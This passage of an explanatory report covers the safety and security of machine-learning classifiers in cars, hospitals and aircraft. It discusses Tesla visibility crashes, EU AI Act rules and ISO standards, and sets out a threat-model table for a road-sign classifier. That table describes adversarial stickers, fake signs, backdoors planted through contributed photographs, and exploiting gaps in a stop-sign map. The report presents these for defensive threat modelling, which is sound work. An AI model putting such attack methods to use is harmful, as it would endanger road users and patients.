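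The same memory makes it easier to fool a car with a fake sign, because the car remembers the sign after detecting it. A fake sign that has a 10% chance of success at each of ten moments will succeed at least once on 65% of approaches. Wang and colleagues calculated that the difference in success rates between fake-sign attacks and attacks that hide a real sign can exceed 90 percentage points. When they recalculated earlier results for hiding attacks to include the memory, some published success rates of roughly 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had the model's weights.

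These tests are good evidence that no existing sticker works on every car, but weaker evidence about any one combination of sticker and car. An attack that works half the time would fail three times in a row one time in eight. The researchers also drove at 5 mph, on a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. At 30 mph a car covers the last 50 metres in under four seconds instead of 22, so it has fewer chances to detect the sign, and a hiding attack might work more often. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of US cars with sign recognition, but they counted all sales of five brands and tested only one model from each of four.

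A successful attack in these tests meant the car did not show the sign on its display. A driver who was watching the road could still have seen the sign. The consequences would be worse in a car that relied on the classifier to stop.

### Crashes in glare and fog

In March 2026, NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, moved its investigation of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" to a more detailed stage that covers about 3.2 million vehicles. The system steers and brakes, but the driver has to supervise it. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. NHTSA is examining six more recent incidents.

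Full Self-Driving relies only on cameras, and Tesla added software to detect when visibility is poor. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare or airborne dust, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. NHTSA found further crashes in Tesla's answers, and in each one the system lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

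These crashes involved vehicles rather than signs, but they resemble the case of the classifier in the bottom row of the table because poor visibility affected one frame after another. If the software that should warn the driver estimates visibility from the same cameras used for driving, poor visibility can cause both the driving and the warning to fail.

Tesla cars had both cameras and radar until the company began removing radar in 2021. Radar can't read a sign, but it can detect a vehicle ahead in glare and in most fog. In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for all material related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. The title doesn't prove that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes, and an open investigation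 is not a finding that the cars are defective.

Tesla has also updated how its software detects poor visibility. By its own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In 2025 it told investors that a new way of processing the camera signal eliminates the effect of glare. In March 2026, NHTSA still had no information on when Tesla had installed the visibility update or in which cars.

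Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these figures. Tesla described gaps in its data that NHTSA thinks could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA has since asked for the monthly distance driven in each mode, but a safety engineer would also need to know how much of that distance was in fog or glare.

### Scans, records and new scanners

Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to look for pneumonia in chest X-rays, and somebody wants to change one patient's diagnosis. They could break into the image archive and alter the X-ray. Raff and colleagues object that it would be easier to change the patient's record. They are usually right, because writing a false diagnosis takes a few words and no knowledge of the classifier.

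A doctor who doubts an altered record can open the X-ray and see that the two disagree. Changing the X-ray too slightly for anyone to see has the same drawback, because the altered image fools the classifier but still shows the doctor the disease. Such a change is mainly useful where nobody looks at the image.

It is also more useful to someone who is entitled to supply the scan. Suppose an insurer uses a classifier to check whether an operation was necessary, and a clinic wants payment for unnecessary ones. The clinic doesn't have to break into anything, because it takes the X-rays and sends them to the insurer. It also writes the patient's record, so it can make the record and the X-rays agree.

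A new scanner can do more harm than any of these attackers. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) uses an upgraded X-ray machine as an example of a natural change, because the upgrade can alter the format or appearance of every image. If the classifier misses 5% of pneumonia cases on the old machine and 10% on the new one, a hospital with 2,000 cases a year would miss 100 more. An attacker would have to alter at least 100 scans to cause as many extra misses.

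The hospital can detect this with a modest test. Among 100 confirmed cases from the new machine, it would expect about ten misses instead of five, but it would see ten or more about 3% of the time even at the old rate. With 400 cases, it would expect 40 misses instead of 20, and 40 would be very unlikely at the old rate.

Moving the classifier to a hospital where pneumonia is rarer can make its alarms less reliable, even if the pictures look the same. Suppose it detects 95% of pneumonia cases and correctly clears 95% of healthy patients. If 10% of patients have pneumonia, 68% of its alarms are correct. If 1% have it, only 16% are correct, and doctors may start to ignore the alarms.

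A control against one of these risks may do nothing about the other. If the scanner digitally signs each picture, the hospital can tell whether anybody has altered it since, but a genuine picture from an unfamiliar machine also has a valid signature. Testing the new machine finds the unfamiliar pictures but does not reveal an intruder in the archive.

### A camera that looks for the runway

Aviation regulators treat safety and security as related but separate work. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, put safety assessment and information security in different sections of the first issue of its machine learning guidance. The second issue, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, covers systems that assist a person and systems that work with a person as a team. In the draft of that issue, EASA scaled its requirements to the level of risk and added another scale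 for the information security requirements.

Suppose an aircraft uses a camera to find the runway. For a large aeroplane, a catastrophic failure should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. If the camera puts the runway in the wrong place on one landing in 10,000, and flights last an hour, then the crew or another instrument must catch all but about one in 100,000 of these errors. The safety assessment has to show that this detection rate is realistic. If haze causes the camera error, it may well also hide the runway from the pilots, so their eyesight is not an independent check. Satellite navigation would be a better check, since haze doesn't affect it.

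The security assessment covers who might interfere with the camera or satellite navigation. An attacker who can jam satellite navigation may wait for a hazy day, when the camera is less reliable, and two failures that the safety assessment treated as independent would then happen together. The security assessment also has to cover tampering with the camera system's training images and software updates. An airport fence makes it much harder to put a sticker on a runway than on a stop sign, but people outside the fence can still point a laser at an aircraft.

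### What the rules require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers both accidental failures and deliberate attacks. Its fourth paragraph requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and suggests backup and fail-safe plans. Its fifth paragraph requires resilience against unauthorised people who try to change a system's use, outputs or performance. It lists data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

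The Act sets no minimum accuracy under attack and no budget ε. European standards are meant to supply the technical details. According to iTeh Standards' page on the draft standard *prEN 18282*, it will give objective criteria for deciding whether a measure against such attacks is adequate.

Article 15 does not apply yet. The European Union postponed the rules for high-risk systems in July 2026, partly because the standards were late. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) explains that they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those that select job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* traces the first date to the Act's new Article 113. A manufacturer that lawfully sold a system before its date can keep selling the same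 model afterwards, unless it changes the design significantly. Hospitals may therefore still buy classifiers in 2029 that never had to meet Article 15.

Article 15 applies to cars and aircraft only indirectly. The Act lists them in Section B of its first annex, and Cooley notes that most of the high-risk rules don't apply directly to products in that section. Instead, the European Union has to take the requirements into account when it writes the rules for each sector. This has begun in aviation, where EASA published proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025 in response to the Act, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025).

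Two international standards give carmakers more specific guidance. ISO 26262 covers hazards from broken parts, while ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken and nobody has attacked the system. For example, a camera and its software may work as designed but still miss a stop sign because the sun is low behind it. The standard calls a circumstance like the low sun a triggering condition. Manufacturers must look for triggering conditions, improve the system or restrict where it operates, and test it in both known and unfamiliar situations. They must also keep watching for new hazards after selling the car.

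ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 standard, covers cybersecurity in road vehicles. The manufacturer lists what an attacker might want to damage or misuse, works out the possible routes, and rates the harm and feasibility of each. It then decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk. The feasibility rating doesn't depend on how often anyone has tried an attack, so an attack can stay on the list even if nobody has reported one.

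One method in this standard rates an attack's feasibility by five factors: the time it takes and the attacker's expertise, knowledge of the system, window of opportunity and equipment. Keeping the weights secret mainly affects the attacker's knowledge of the system. An attacker can design a sticker on a public model without any secret knowledge, and has all night to put it on a stop sign on a quiet road. The standard also offers a simpler method that rates remote attacks as the most feasible and physical ones as the least. That makes sense for an attacker who has to get inside the car, but it could badly underrate a sticker on a sign that anyone can reach.

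Which of the two standards applies depends on intent. A band's sticker on a stop sign comes under ISO 21448 if a fan put it there, and under ISO/SAE 21434 if someone put it there to make cars crash. A manufacturer with separate teams for the two standards should keep one shared list of hazards, because otherwise each team may assume the other is handling stickers.

### A threat model for the road-sign classifier

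Suppose the car drives itself and must stop at every stop sign. It has the classifier, a stored map of stop signs, and sensors that detect other traffic. The manufacturer fine-tuned a public image model on its own photographs and some contributed by the public. In its threat model, the manufacturer assumes that an attacker can reach any sign, buy a car and take it apart, download the public model, and contribute photographs. It also considers an attacker who breaks into the update system or runs a program on the car's computer.

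| Hazard | Access it needs | Main control | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, fog or glare hides the sign | None | Training on varied weather; the map; a lower speed | The map is out of date |
| The car meets unfamiliar foreign signs | None | Tests on local signs before the car may drive there | The tests miss a rare sign |
| Somebody designs a sticker on a surrogate | The roadside and a public model | The map, with adversarial training as an extra | The sticker exceeds the budget used in training |
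| Somebody designs a sticker with the real weights | The roadside and one car to take apart | Encrypted weights, then the same controls as above | The weights leak |
| Somebody removes a stop sign or puts up a fake one | The roadside | The map; gentle braking | The map lacks a new or temporary sign |
| Somebody plants a backdoor in the photographs | A way to contribute pictures, and later the roadside | Checks on the data and the finished model | The trigger looks harmless to the checkers |
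| Somebody replaces the weights file | The update system | A digital signature that the car checks before loading | The attacker steals the signing key |
| Somebody changes the weights in memory | A program on the car's computer | Separation from other programs; repeated checks | The change happens between two checks |

Secrecy is the first control in only one row. It delays an attacker who wants the real weights, but the similar attack in the row above doesn't need them. Adversarial training helps with small changes to a sign but not with a missing sign, a backdoor or a new weights file. The map appears most often because it doesn't depend on what the camera sees.

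The map's benefit depends on how the car combines it with the classifier. Suppose the car stops if either one indicates a stop sign, and that the classifier misses 1% of signs and the map lacks 2%. If these errors are independent, the car misses one sign in 5,000. A sticker that always fools the classifier raises this to one in 50 if the attacker picks a junction at random. An attacker who can look at the map will pick a junction whose sign is missing from it, and the car will then miss the sign every time. The manufacturer should therefore protect the map from tampering and correct its errors quickly, starting with the most dangerous junctions.

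The same rule makes unnecessary stops more common. If the classifier reports a false stop sign at 0.1% of junctions and the map does so at 0.5%, the car stops needlessly at about 0.6% of junctions. Someone with a printed sign can also make it stop whenever they like. If the car requires several clear frames before it accepts a sign, fake signs become less effective but hiding attacks become easier. The memory that Wang and colleagues discovered has the opposite effect. At moderate speed, a needless stop is usually less dangerous than a missed sign, provided the car brakes gently enough for the traffic behind.

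The car also needs a safe fallback for when it can't rely on the camera. Suppose it takes one second to react and then brakes fairly gently, at 3 metres per second squared. At 50 km/h it needs about 46 metres to stop. If fog prevents it from recognising a sign more than 30 metres away, it should drive at no more than about 39 km/h to be able to stop in time. This rule works whether fog, dirt or a laser has shortened the camera's range, as long as the car detects the change. The manufacturer should therefore test the detection of poor visibility as thoroughly as the sign classifier, and preferably use other sensors for it as well as the camera.

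A person supervising the car may be another fallback, but only if the warning comes early. At 50 km/h, the car must warn the driver about 70 metres before a junction to give five seconds' notice, and a camera with a range of 30 metres can't detect the junction that early. The car should start slowing down as it warns the driver.

The manufacturer then has to test each hazard in the table as it would occur. For fog, it should count missed signs over whole approaches. For stickers, its testers should have the real weights and know about the map, since a determined attacker may eventually have both. To test the data checks, it can plant a harmless backdoor in some of its own photographs and see whether the staff who check them find it.

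The one remaining serious case is a junction that isn't on the map and where a sticker hides the sign. There the car has to notice crossing traffic and give way. It needs that ability anyway, because a human driver on the other road may also fail to stop.
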